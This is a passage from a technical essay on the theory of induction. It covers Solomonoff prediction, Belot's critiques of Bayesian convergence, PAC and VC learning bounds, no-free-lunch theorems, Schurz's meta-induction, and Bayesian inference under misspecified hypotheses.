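He also asks why anyone who has given up on computability should prefer the universal semi-measure to the plain mixture over computable measures, whose probabilities, unlike the semi-measure's, always sum to one. There seems to be little reason to prefer it for a predictor that nobody will run. Its main advantage is that we can approximate its probabilities for whole sequences from below, which matters more to the theory of computation than to forecasting.

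### Ockham's razor, the choice of machine and the ideal predictor

In passages Sterkenburg quotes, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi suggest that Solomonoff induction may solve the problem of induction rigorously, and Jordi Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues write that it arguably has.

The universal semi-measure favours sequences with short descriptions, because shorter inputs have higher probabilities, and it converges in every computable world. Some take this to justify Ockham's razor. Sterkenburg replies that the proof of convergence does not use the preference for short descriptions. The proof requires only dominance, which any positive weights provide. We can also obtain the same class of universal semi-measures without mentioning description length, by giving computable weights to a list of all the semi-computable semi-measures.

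The weights affect how much the seeker loses before it converges. If short programs have high weights, the seeker loses little in worlds that a short program describes. Because the weights must sum to one, the other programs then get lower weights and weaker bounds. Someone who expects the actual world to be simple has a good reason to choose these weights, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a simple world.

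The choice of universal machine makes a negligible difference to the average log loss over a long enough sequence, but it can have an enormous effect on a particular prediction. Any universal machine can imitate any other after reading a fixed code. If the code has c bits, changing machines adds at most c bits to the total log loss, though c can be arbitrarily large, depending on the machines.

For example, we can build a second machine from a universal machine U. If the first input bit is 0, the second machine prints a thousand black ravens followed by white ones forever. If the first bit is 1 and the next hundred are all 0, it runs U on the remaining input. Otherwise it prints nothing. The second machine is also universal, and a seeker using it never has a total loss more than 101 bits above that of a seeker using U. But after a thousand black ravens, the seeker using the second machine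 gives another black one a probability of less than one in 10³⁰. If the next raven is black, that seeker loses at least 100 bits on that prediction and from then on predicts exactly as it would with U.

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that defenders of Solomonoff prediction can't combine two of their replies to critics. One reply is that all these predictors eventually converge to the same true probabilities. The other answers the complaint that the predictors are uncomputable by recommending computable approximations. The convergence theorem applies to the uncomputable predictors, and no computable approximation has the same long-run behavior. Two people who use different approximations may therefore disagree forever, even if a computable measure generates the data.

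Solomonoff described algorithmic probability as a "gold standard" for systems that make inductions. Legg (2006) takes a similar view in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, writing that we could consider sequence prediction solved if Solomonoff's model were computable. He also regards some practical methods, which choose hypotheses by how well they compress the data, as approximations to this model that are less general and need more data.

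Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal of Solomonoff induction gives designers any guidance. For any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and a limit on computing steps that make the predictor count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Advice to approximate it therefore rules out no computable predictor unless someone also argues for a particular machine. Without that argument, the advice is roughly to include as many hypotheses as possible.

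He applies this to a 2025 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues. They found that certain neural networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute functions that a common compression method can describe briefly, and they noted a resemblance to Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg thinks this tendency may be important for understanding how these networks generalise, but only as evidence of one particular bias, which suits some data and not others. His criticism seems right about the universal ideal. The mathematics is more useful for smaller classes of hypotheses, where a designer can list ones a computer can handle, choose the weights and calculate the regret bound, as with the boxes.

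### Probabilities for the sentences of a rich language

So far, the hypotheses have been rules for generating sequences. A scientist also wants to give probabilities to general statements, which may involve arithmetic. Putnam asked for a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and for probabilities that a learning machine could use. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that several natural ways of meeting both requirements fail.

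Mercier and colleagues start with a framework that Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed in 1982. It gives every truth of arithmetic a probability of 1, and it makes the probability of "some number has property F" equal to the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one number up to n has it. Mercier and colleagues prove that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. True arithmetical sentences would have probability 1 and false ones 0, so a formula that defined the probabilities would also define arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that.

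Gaifman and Snir knew of the problem and required a definition only for simple empirical sentences, such as "raven 50 is black". Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the rich language that was the reason for including arithmetic. They weaken the conditions so that only sentences provable from the usual axioms must have probability 1. Programs can then approximate some suitable probabilities in the limit, but they give no bound on the error at any stage.

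No program can compute such probabilities, even under the weaker conditions. If one could, a second program could go through the sentences of arithmetic, adding each sentence or its negation to a growing theory while keeping the theory's probability above zero. The resulting theory would be consistent and decide every sentence, but Gödel's work implies that no program can produce such a theory that contains the usual axioms.

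This doesn't affect a seeker with a modest list of hypotheses, such as the 5,832 diagrams. It does affect a seeker that reasons with whole theories, as McCarthy wanted, if its beliefs must also be probabilities that respect all the logical consequences of its axioms. Such a seeker would have to know every theorem before its first observation. Mercier and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement, for example that a seeker that has learned A and that A implies B can conclude B. Nobody has yet worked out whether this gives a satisfactory computable system.

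### Belot's objection to Bayesian self-assurance

Some convergence theorems use a Bayesian's own prior instead of the true probabilities. Paul Lévy's theorem of 1937 implies that, for any well-defined question about the whole sequence of observations, she must give probability 1 to the claim that her beliefs will converge to the right answer. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, objects that Bayesianism makes a kind of arrogance compulsory. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

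Belot's argument applies, for example, to the question of whether only finitely many ravens are white. He calls a prior open-minded about such a question if, whatever the seeker has seen so far, some further observations would raise its probability for "finitely many" to at least one half and others would lower it below one half. An adversary can therefore keep a seeker with such a prior changing its mind forever, much as in the earlier proof that no seeker can decide this question in the limit.

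He then shows that the sequences with this effect are typical in a topological sense. Suppose two players take turns adding any finite block of ravens to the sequence. The second player wants the seeker to keep changing its mind, and she can force another change on each of her turns, whatever the first player does. Topologists count a set of sequences as typical if the second player can always ensure that the finished sequence is in it. The seeker's prior gives the set of sequences that keep changing its mind a probability of zero.

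*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot 2013) proves a similar result for every forecaster, open-minded or not. Days fall into two groups, those on which the forecaster gives snow a probability of at least one half and those on which the probability is lower. In the long run, a calibrated forecaster's average probability in each group matches the share of days in that group on which it snows. The second player makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below one half. By continuing for long enough on every turn, she can make the average probability in one of the groups differ from the share of snowy days by at least a quarter. Every forecaster is therefore badly calibrated on typical sequences, although every Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated.

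Bayesians can reply that topological size is no guide to what we should expect. For example, the sequences of coin tosses in which the share of heads tends to one half are topologically negligible (Zaffora Blando 2024, *Pride and Probability*). If we expected topologically typical sequences, we would expect a fair coin's share of heads not to settle at one half. Belot's defenders can answer that a topological standard at least doesn't depend on the seeker's own opinions, but the coin example makes it hard to treat the standard as a measure of risk.

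Another reply, from Brian Skyrms in 1984, is that the probability in the theorem is the seeker's own degree of belief. She already believes that the actual sequence lies outside a set with probability zero, so it makes no sense to ask her why she should. This shows that her beliefs fit together, but it gives an outside observer no reason to share her confidence, since the ornithologist who believed only in the coin was just as confident.

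Huttegger (2015) argues in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that the worry largely disappears if we consider learning from a finite number of observations, however large. Zaffora Blando keeps the infinite setting and asks for which questions the problem arises. Suppose a seeker estimates a temperature whose binary digits arrive one at a time. If its prior gives every finite sequence a positive probability, it converges on every sequence. But sufficiently complex kinds of question always include some on which failure is typical. She also points out that no prior can be open-minded in Belot's sense about every question, which makes it doubtful that rationality requires such open-mindedness.

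Priors can also mislead a seeker in ordinary statistical problems. Dominance requires a positive weight on the truth, but a prior can't give a positive weight to each of the uncountably many possible biases of a coin. For coins, a prior works if it gives positive probability to every interval of biases. But according to Belot, David Freedman proved in 1963 that the corresponding condition is not enough when each observation has infinitely many possible outcomes. For any two hypotheses, some prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first but makes the seeker ever more certain of the second when the first is true. Other priors succeed whatever the truth is, so the designer has to choose one and prove that it works.

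Other Bayesians, including Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, avoid the compulsory certainty by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Lévy's theorem depends on this rule, so a Bayesian who gives it up may doubt that she will converge, but she can also lose a stronger guarantee. With countable additivity, she can set aside some sequences with a total probability of, say, 1%, and for any desired accuracy there is a single deadline after which her predictions stay that accurate on all the others. This deadline depends on her prior, so it is no more objective than her certainty.

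Nielsen proposed in 2021 that two conditions on a prior are together equivalent to this stronger guarantee, even without countable additivity. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) refutes half of this claim by constructing a prior that meets both conditions and converges with probability 1 but lacks the guarantee. The paper also shows that some priors without countable additivity have the guarantee.

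## Bounding the error after a finite amount of data

A seeker that works down a list of hypotheses, or averages many of them, may be certain to predict well eventually, but its designer often can't say when. Someone who can collect only 300 observations needs a theorem about the error after that many. Valiant's criterion, an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, makes such theorems possible if the designer assumes something about how the observations arise. Other theorems need no assumptions about the data, but they only limit how much worse the seeker predicts than a stated set of rival methods.

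### How many examples the sealed box needs

Suppose somebody draws a word (a finite sequence of key presses, such as abba) from a probability distribution D. They reset the box to state 1, press the keys and record whether the lamp is on at the end. They do this m times, drawing each word independently. The seeker then picks any one of the 5,832 diagrams that agrees with all m records. The error of a diagram is the probability that it gives the wrong lamp reading for a new word drawn from D.

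Call a diagram bad if its error is greater than ε. A bad diagram agrees with one random record with probability less than 1 − ε, so it agrees with all m with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the class H contains |H| diagrams, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The true diagram always survives, so the seeker has something to pick, and with probability at least 1 − δ its pick is not bad. This meets Valiant's "probably approximately correct" (PAC) criterion. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives (8.67 + 4.61)/0.05, which rounds up to 266 examples. If we count the 1,054 distinct behaviours instead, 232 examples are enough.

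The number of examples needed grows slowly with the size of the class. For boxes with twenty states, about 2,800 examples are enough, though finding a diagram that fits them may take far too long.

The proof assumes that some diagram in the class is right, that the records are correct, that the draws are independent and, most importantly, that future words come from the same distribution D. The seeker doesn't need to know D. But if D only produces words made of b's, the seeker may be completely wrong about key a. If somebody later starts pressing a, the 5% bound no longer applies, and the seeker could not have predicted the change from the 266 examples. Statistical tests can sometimes detect such a change after it happens.

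The seeker that predicts by majority vote makes at most 12 mistakes, whatever the distribution of words, but it could make them after a million easy words. If we assume that future words resemble the sample, we can bound the error after a finite number of words.

### Infinite classes

The formula is useless when H is infinite, but a seeker may still be able to learn such a class from a fixed number of examples. Suppose a storm follows exactly when the air pressure is at or below some unknown number c, which could be any real number. The seeker predicts a storm whenever the pressure is no higher than the highest pressure it has seen before a storm. It errs only on days with pressures between that value and c. Its error can exceed 5% only if no sampled day had a pressure in the range just below c that contains 5% of all days. With 90 independent days, the chance of this is less than 1%.

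Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found the general measure of richness that replaces ln|H|. A class shatters a set of instances if its hypotheses produce every possible yes-or-no labelling of those instances. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. The storm thresholds have VC dimension 1, since no threshold predicts a storm at the higher of two pressures and calm at the lower. The class of three-state boxes has a VC dimension of at most 10, because shattering 11 words would require 2¹¹ = 2,048 behaviours, more than the class contains.

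A finite VC dimension helps because such a class can label a large sample in relatively few ways. For example, intervals on a line, which have VC dimension 2, produce only 5,051 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings of 100 points. The proof uses this fact by comparing the sample of m examples with a second, imaginary sample of the same size, which reduces the problem to counting labellings of 2m instances. If some hypothesis in a class of VC dimension d is perfect, the number of examples needed is at most proportional to (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

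As Sterkenburg (2024) explains in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, a class is learnable in this sense if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The class of all boxes with finitely many states has infinite VC dimension, because for any finite set of words and any lamp settings, some large enough machine fits them. So no single number of examples is enough for the whole class. A seeker that works down the list of machines still finds the right one eventually if it sees the result of every word.

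### When no hypothesis is perfect

If some lamp readings are wrong, or if the box has more than three states, no diagram may fit all the records. The seeker can instead pick the diagram with the fewest errors on the sample, a method called empirical risk minimization. The guarantee is then that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen diagram's error is at most ε above that of the best diagram in the class. If the best diagram is wrong 30% of the time and ε = 0.05, the chosen one will probably be wrong at most 35% of the time.

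This takes many more examples. We can use the inequality that gave 738 tosses for estimating one coin, applied to all the diagrams together. If

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ every diagram's error rate on the sample is within ε/2 of its true error. The seeker's pick did at least as well on the sample as the best diagram did, so its true error can be at most ε higher. For the 5,832 diagrams, with the same ε and δ as before, this takes 11,176 examples instead of 266. One error no longer rules a diagram out, and the seeker has to distinguish a diagram that is wrong 10% of the time from one that is wrong 15% of the time.

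The seeker can also use the same calculation to estimate how good its pick is. If the pick is wrong on 30% of the sample, its true error is probably between 27.5% and 32.5%. The seeker can therefore discover that its whole class is poor, but it can't repair the class this way.

Sterkenburg derives a qualified version of Ockham's razor from these bounds. A reason to choose a simpler class is that it needs fewer examples. But the bounds only compare the seeker with the best hypothesis in its own class, so a simple class is no use if it leaves out every good hypothesis. Simplicity here is a property of the class, not of the hypotheses in it, so a class containing a single very complicated hypothesis counts as simple because its VC dimension is zero.

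### No free lunch

The "no-free-lunch" theorems rule out an algorithm that needs no class at all. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) discusses a textbook version by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. This version applies to any algorithm that turns a sample of labelled instances into a rule for labelling all instances. If the sample size n is at most half the number of possible instances, there is a distribution D, with correct labels, for which the algorithm's expected error is at least 1/4 but some other algorithm has no error.

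To prove this, we take 2n instances, let D draw each with equal probability, and label each by tossing a fair coin. A sample of n examples leaves at least half of the instances unseen. The algorithm has no information about their labels, so it gets each one right with probability 1/2. Its expected error, averaged over all 2²ⁿ labellings, is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. So at least one labelling gives an expected error of at least 1/4, and we let that labelling be the true one. An algorithm that ignores the data and always outputs this labelling makes no errors.

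The theorem still assumes independent draws, correct labels and an unchanging distribution, and drops only the restriction to a class. The proof also shows why a class with infinite VC dimension can't be learned. For every n, such a class shatters some set of 2n instances, so it contains every labelling used in the proof.

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that all prediction rules have the same expected error on unseen instances when we average uniformly over all possible ways the world might label them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with an example in which we predict, each morning for three days, whether our oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 deterministic prediction rules. For any rule, each pattern of right and wrong predictions occurs in exactly one history, so the rule is always right in one history, wrong once in three,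 wrong twice in three and always wrong in one. If the histories are equally probable, every rule has an expected error of one half.

Wolpert concluded that all algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, a standard example, chooses between algorithms by testing them on data held back from training. Wolpert argues, most recently in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), that cross-validation has no more formal justification than anti-cross-validation, which chooses the algorithm that did worst on that data. He is asking what anyone can prove without assumptions about the world, and doesn't deny that cross-validation works well in practice.

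But the uniform average is itself a strong assumption. Giving all colour sequences equal probability amounts to adopting the coin hypothesis of the ornithologist who could never learn that all ravens are black. Wolpert replies that changing the weights could help any algorithm as easily as its rivals, so whoever uses an algorithm must justify the weights that favour it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must justify his own weights, and also the idea that there is any objective probability distribution over possible worlds. I find the second point stronger, but it doesn't affect the textbook theorem, whose proof uses coin tosses only to show that a bad labelling exists.

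### Justifying an algorithm relative to its class

The sceptical reading of the no-free-lunch theorems goes back to David Hume. He argued that no deduction can show that induction will work, because there is no contradiction in induction failing. He also argued that we can't appeal to its past success, because that would itself be an induction. The theorems make the first half of his argument precise. If every algorithm fails in some worlds, we seem to need a general assumption that our world suits the algorithms we use, and nobody knows how to justify one.

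Sterkenburg and Grünwald deny that we need a single assumption of this kind. They draw on Elliott Sober's objection to Hume that although every inductive inference needs some assumption about the world, it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. On their account, many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model. The model is the class of hypotheses for empirical risk minimization, and the prior and the hypotheses it covers for a Bayesian. The no-free-lunch theorems apply only after someone fixes the model, which leaves a rule that depends on the data alone.

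We can then judge how well an algorithm uses the model we give it. With n independent examples, the expected error of empirical risk minimization is at most √(ln|H|/(2n)) above the lowest error in the class. For the 5,832 diagrams and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.021. The opposite algorithm, which picks the diagram with the most errors on the sample, has an expected error at most the same amount below the highest error in the class. If the box really has three states, the worst diagram reverses every lamp setting and is wrong about every word. So we have a clear reason to prefer the first algorithm, whichever class we supply.

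Cross-validation has a similar defence. In a simplified version, we train 1,000 algorithms on half of 10,000 examples and keep the one that does best on the other half. The chosen algorithm's expected error exceeds that of the best of the 1,000 by at most about 0.026.

This answers the claim that all algorithms are equally justified, but it doesn't show that a particular prediction is likely to be right. For that we also need a reason to believe that the class contains a good hypothesis and that the examples are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this and grant that looking for such reasons leads back to Hume's problem. They also note that algorithm and model are much less clearly separate in deep neural networks, whose success still lacks a good explanation.

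### Belot's stronger negative results

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, avoids the dispute over uniform averages by comparing the set of sequences on which a method succeeds with the set on which it fails. In his simplest case, a method predicts the terms of an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and it succeeds if all its predictions are right from some point on. Every method succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. This is because each sequence on which a method succeeds consists of a finite beginning extended forever by the method's own predictions, and there are only countably many finite beginnings.

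If a method may keep making errors as long as their share tends to zero, it can succeed on uncountably many sequences, but the set of those sequences is still negligible in the topological sense. Belot proves related results for methods that forecast probabilities and for computable methods that face only computable sequences.

He also shows that no method is best. Every method has an "evil twin" that always makes the opposite prediction and succeeds only where the original fails. And for every method, another succeeds on all the same sequences and on others. We can construct one from the original method and any list of additional sequences. The new method follows the original until it makes an error, then follows the first listed sequence that fits the data until that sequence fails, then returns to the original, and so on. If either approach would eventually stop making errors, so will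 the combination. Some methods are therefore strictly better than others, contrary to Wolpert's claim that all methods are equivalent.

Belot's results show how much a designer must exclude from the world class before any method can be reliable. They don't show that failure is probable, since countable sets and topologically negligible sets can both have probability one. One can also still reply that the designer supplies a model, and that the guarantee for a seeker built for three-state boxes never covered every sequence.

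### Predicting with no assumption about the data

Now suppose the box need not follow any rule, and a hidden operator may even set the lamp to defeat the seeker. Somebody else presses the keys. Each of the 5,832 diagrams is a method for predicting the next lamp reading, and the seeker wants low regret relative to these methods.

The seeker can't always do this by copying the method with the best record so far. If it must answer "on" or "off", the operator can make every answer wrong. After 10,000 rounds the seeker has then made 10,000 errors, while at least one of the methods "always on" and "always off" has made at most 5,000. The seeker therefore has to hedge by predicting a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the lamp comes on and 0 if it doesn't, and the loss is the distance between the prediction and the outcome.

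The exponential-weights algorithm hedges as follows.

1. Give each method the weight e^(−ηL), where L is its total loss so far and η is a positive number chosen in advance.
2. Predict the weighted average of the methods' predictions.
3. Observe the lamp, add each method's new loss to its total, and repeat.

To bound the regret, we follow the sum of the weights. It starts at N, the number of methods, and after T rounds it is at least e^(−ηL*), where L* is the total loss of the best method. An inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding implies that when the seeker loses ℓ in a round, the sum shrinks at least to e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value. If the seeker's total loss is L, then e^(−ηL*) ≤ N e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

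L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2). With N = 5,832 and T = 10,000, η is about 0.083, so a diagram with ten more errors than another has about 43% of the other's weight. The seeker's total loss exceeds the best diagram's by at most about 208, or 0.021 per round, whatever the operator does.

This choice of η requires knowing T in advance. A seeker that doesn't know T can lower η as it goes, and its regret is then at most about 0.052 per round, by a bound in Schurz's *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (2024). Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that no algorithm can improve on the general form √(ln N / T) for every loss function of this kind. With log loss and η = 1, the algorithm is a Bayesian mixture with equal weights, and its total regret stays below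 a constant.

The formula and the resulting figure of 0.021 per round are the same as for empirical risk minimization with 10,000 examples. But the earlier bound limits the error on future examples, assuming they come from the same distribution, while the bound for exponential weights covers only the rounds already played. The operator could follow one diagram perfectly for 10,000 rounds and abandon it in the next.

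The result is also consistent with Wolpert's. Averaged over all possible lamp sequences, exponential weights loses one half per round, like every other method. But the diagrams include "always on" and "always off", so its loss over 10,000 rounds never exceeds about 5,208. It does much better than one half per round on the few sequences that some diagram predicts well, and slightly worse on others.

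### Schurz's defence of induction

Gerhard Schurz uses these theorems to answer Hume. He agrees that nobody can prove induction reliable, meaning more successful than chance by some margin, because in some possible worlds no method is reliable. But he argues that we can still prove a method optimal, meaning that in the long run it does at least as well as the best method available, even in worlds where no method is reliable.

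Reichenbach had made his version of this argument for the rule that estimates long-run frequencies from observed ones. But suppose one black raven is followed by two white ones, then four black, eight white, and so on. The share of black ravens never settles, so the rule's estimates never converge, although the pattern is easy to predict. A clairvoyant, if there were one, might also do better than any rule based on past events.

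Schurz therefore proposes meta-induction, which applies induction to the prediction methods themselves. The seeker weights each available method by its record, as in the exponential-weights algorithm. If a clairvoyant has the best record, the seeker will soon follow her. The regret bound makes this policy optimal in every world, and its proof doesn't assume that the future resembles the past. So far, scientific induction has predicted better than its non-inductive rivals, so a seeker who uses meta-induction should favor it. Schurz argues that this is not circular because meta-induction was already justified without assuming that induction works.

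Wolpert objects that this account favours a prior friendly to induction. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, denies that meta-induction depends on any particular prior. The regret bound supports his claim because it holds for each sequence separately.

A more serious difficulty is that all the available methods may predict badly. If a fair coin sets the lamp, no method can beat chance on average. But the pool may also lack a method that predicts an obvious pattern, as when the ravens alternated in colour and the only methods were "always black" and "always white". Meta-induction succeeds whenever a method in its pool does, which is a much weaker guarantee than succeeding whenever success is possible.

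Adding more methods is the natural remedy, but the theorem above covers only a fixed, finite pool. Sterkenburg (2019), in a follow-up with the same main title, argues that Schurz needs optimality for a pool that can expand. *Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) replies by extending the theorem to pools that grow more slowly than exponentially. The bound √(ln N / (2T)) suggests why this is the limit. If N doubles every round, ln N grows in proportion to T, so the bound never shrinks. With 2ᵀ methods, the pool could contain one for every possible sequence of T readings. One of them would then always be right, and no seeker could be guaranteed to match it. People are unlikely to invent methods that fast, so the extension seems to deal with growth, but it doesn't help with a good method that nobody has proposed.

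The step from past records to the next prediction is harder to defend. The theorem limits average regret, and adding a hundred foolish predictions to a long run barely changes the average. Long-run optimality therefore gives little reason to trust scientific induction's prediction for tomorrow. Leah Henderson argues that Schurz's second step relies on an untenable condition about how closely meta-induction approximates the method it favours. Schurz (2023), in *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, replies that a weaker condition is enough. But even if meta-induction now agrees exactly with science, the regret bound doesn't make their shared prediction more likely to be true.

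Sterkenburg objects that the argument can at best justify following science for now, and only for the next prediction. Schurz accepts the first restriction and compares it to the possibility of new evidence overturning any scientific theory. To address the second, he extends the prediction game to events in the distant future, so that methods can also be judged on their record with general claims. He concedes that this doesn't justify laws that are supposed to hold forever, since justifying those requires principles beyond predictive success.

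## Guarantees when no hypothesis is exactly true

A regret bound compares a seeker's predictions with those of its rivals. It holds even if every rival is wrong, but it doesn't establish what the seeker will come to believe. If a Bayesian seeker's list of hypotheses omits the truth, its probabilities for the false ones still sum to one, and each observation still shifts them. Outside mathematics, the list probably does normally omit the truth, if only because the world contains the seeker and much else that is too complicated for it to describe exactly.

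### Updating on a list of false hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but the seeker considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 70% of the time, and gives them equal priors. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A head and a tail together multiply them by about 1.31, so after 50 heads and 50 tails the odds are about 800,000 to one. The data favour 70% whenever heads make up more than about 44% of the tosses. The share of heads tends to one half with probability 1, so the seeker becomes ever more certain of 70%.

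The seeker prefers 70% because it is closer to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the name for the average extra log loss calculated earlier for the noisy lamp. For a fair coin and a hypothesis that gives heads the probability q, it is

½ ln(½/q) + ½ ln(½/(1 − q)).

This comes to 0.087 nats for 70% and 0.223 nats for 20%, where a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. The log odds therefore grow by an average of 0.136 nats per toss.

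The 70% hypothesis is closer to the truth but still leads to bad bets. The seeker would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the next toss lands heads, and it would lose ten cents per ticket on average. Counting the heads would show that 70% is wrong, but Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another.

If 80% replaces 70%, the odds depend only on d, the number of heads minus tails, as with the earlier machine that stored only d. The odds are 4ᵈ to one in favour of 80%. With probability 1, d reaches every positive and negative integer infinitely often. The seeker is more than 99.9% sure of 80% at d = 5 and equally sure of 20% at d = −5, so it swings between these near-certainties forever. The swings don't shrink over time. After 10,000 tosses, there is a 93% chance that the odds are at least a million to one in favour of one hypothesis, although both are equally far from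 the truth.

The same reasoning works for any finite list of hypotheses with positive priors and finite divergences, if the observations are independent draws from one distribution and are also independent under every hypothesis. By the law of large numbers, the log odds between two hypotheses grow at a rate equal to the difference in their divergences. The total probability of the hypotheses that are not closest to the truth therefore tends to zero. Robert Berk extended this result to infinite classes in 1966, under regularity conditions on how the likelihoods vary across the class. The seeker need not settle on one hypothesis if several are equally close, as the 20% and 80% hypotheses show.

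### A regression that goes wrong

Many statisticians expect Bayesian methods to end up near the closest hypothesis and don't worry much about the conditions this requires. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested this on linear regression, one of the most common statistical methods. Their seeker predicts a number Y from up to 50 variables. Under each of its hypotheses, Y is a weighted sum of the first p variables plus random noise whose variance doesn't depend on the variables. The seeker has priors over p, the weights and the variance. In fact, only the first four variables matter, each with a weight of 0.1.

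In one experiment the noise has a variance of 1/40 throughout, so one of the hypotheses is exactly true. In the other, each data point depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, the variables and Y are all exactly zero. On tails, the variables are random as before, but the noise has a variance of 1/20. The average variance is still 1/40, and the hypothesis that was true in the first experiment is now the closest one in the class. It still gives the right average of Y for every value of the variables, and is wrong only in treating the noise as constant. The added points look harmless, since they lie exactly where this hypothesis puts the average of Y.

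Standard Bayesian updating did very well in the first experiment. In the second, it gave most of its probability to hypotheses with many irrelevant variables. Over roughly the first 100 observations, its average squared error was about three times that of the closest hypothesis, and it underestimated its errors. It eventually recovered, but more slowly with 100 candidate variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with infinitely many variables it would never recover. They haven't proved this, though Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved a similar result for a more artificial classification problem.

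In the coin example, a seeker that gives the 20% and 80% hypotheses equal weight predicts heads with probability 0.5, which is exactly right even though both hypotheses are poor. A similar effect helps explain the failure in the regression. Hypotheses with many irrelevant variables make different predictions at most points, but they all predict a Y close to zero when every variable is zero. Their mixture's predictive distribution is therefore narrower at zero than elsewhere. This fits the uneven noise better than any single hypothesis can, so the mixture's log loss is low, as the dominance bound requires. But its squared error is high because the hypotheses in it put the wrong weights on the variables.

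Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) call misspecification "benign" if no mixture of the hypotheses is closer to the truth than the best single one, and "bad" otherwise. The kind of failure they found can occur only in the bad case.

One repair is to learn more slowly. The seeker raises each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the seeker never learns. SafeBayes chooses η by going through the data in order with each candidate value. For each observation, it averages the log losses of the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior from before that observation, and it picks the η with the lowest total. For a fair coin and an equal mixture of the 20% and 80% hypotheses, the mixed prediction loses 0.69 nats per toss, but the individual hypotheses lose 0.92 on average. The score therefore penalises a seeker that predicts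 well only by mixing bad hypotheses. The usual Bayesian methods for choosing η don't help, because they score the mixed prediction.

SafeBayes did almost as well as standard updating in the first experiment and far better in the second. In the second, it needed about twice as many observations to reach a given error, which is reasonable because half of them carried almost no information. However, Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to cause trouble, and the effect is smaller if the added points are close to zero instead of exactly zero. The convergence theorem for SafeBayes also requires a limit on how much the probabilities from two hypotheses can differ, and hypotheses with normally distributed noise don't meet this requirement. In their supplementary material, they accept that SafeBayes can't solve some problems with misspecified hypotheses.

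Even when SafeBayes works, it leads the seeker only to the hypothesis closest to the truth. If a coin is fair and the only hypotheses are that it lands heads 20% or 70% of the time, the seeker will settle on 70%.

### Hypotheses about part of a world

A designer can instead allow hypotheses that leave some features of the world unspecified. For example, a sequence might have a 0 at every even-numbered position, while its odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule, though about half of them are 1s. An ordinary hypothesis must also assign probabilities to the odd-numbered bits, which can prevent the seeker from learning that the even-numbered bits are always 0.

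Suppose the even bits are always 0 and half the odd bits are 1, and the seeker has two hypotheses. The first says that even bits are always 0 and each odd bit has a 1% chance of being 1. The second says that a fair coin sets every bit. The first has a log loss of about 2.3 nats per pair of bits, and the second about 1.4. The seeker therefore becomes certain of the second hypothesis and forever gives each even bit a one-half probability of being 1. Adding a hypothesis that sets even bits to 0 and odd bits by a fair coin would solve this case. In a larger class, though, some other hypothesis might gain more on the odd bits than it loses on the even ones.

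A partial hypothesis avoids the problem because it is a set of probability distributions. Here the set contains every distribution on which all even bits are certain to be 0, with no restriction on the odd bits. One of these distributions gives the actual sequence probability 1. No program can compute that distribution, but the seeker only needs the simple rule that defines the set.

Suppose the seeker scores one point for guessing a bit correctly, loses one for guessing wrongly and scores nothing for passing. If the hypothesis is true, a seeker that guesses 0 on every even bit and passes on every odd one is certain to score one point per pair. No policy can guarantee more, because the hypothesis allows any odd bits. We can then measure the seeker's regret against one point per pair, so failing to predict the odd bits doesn't count against it.

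### Infra-Bayesian regret

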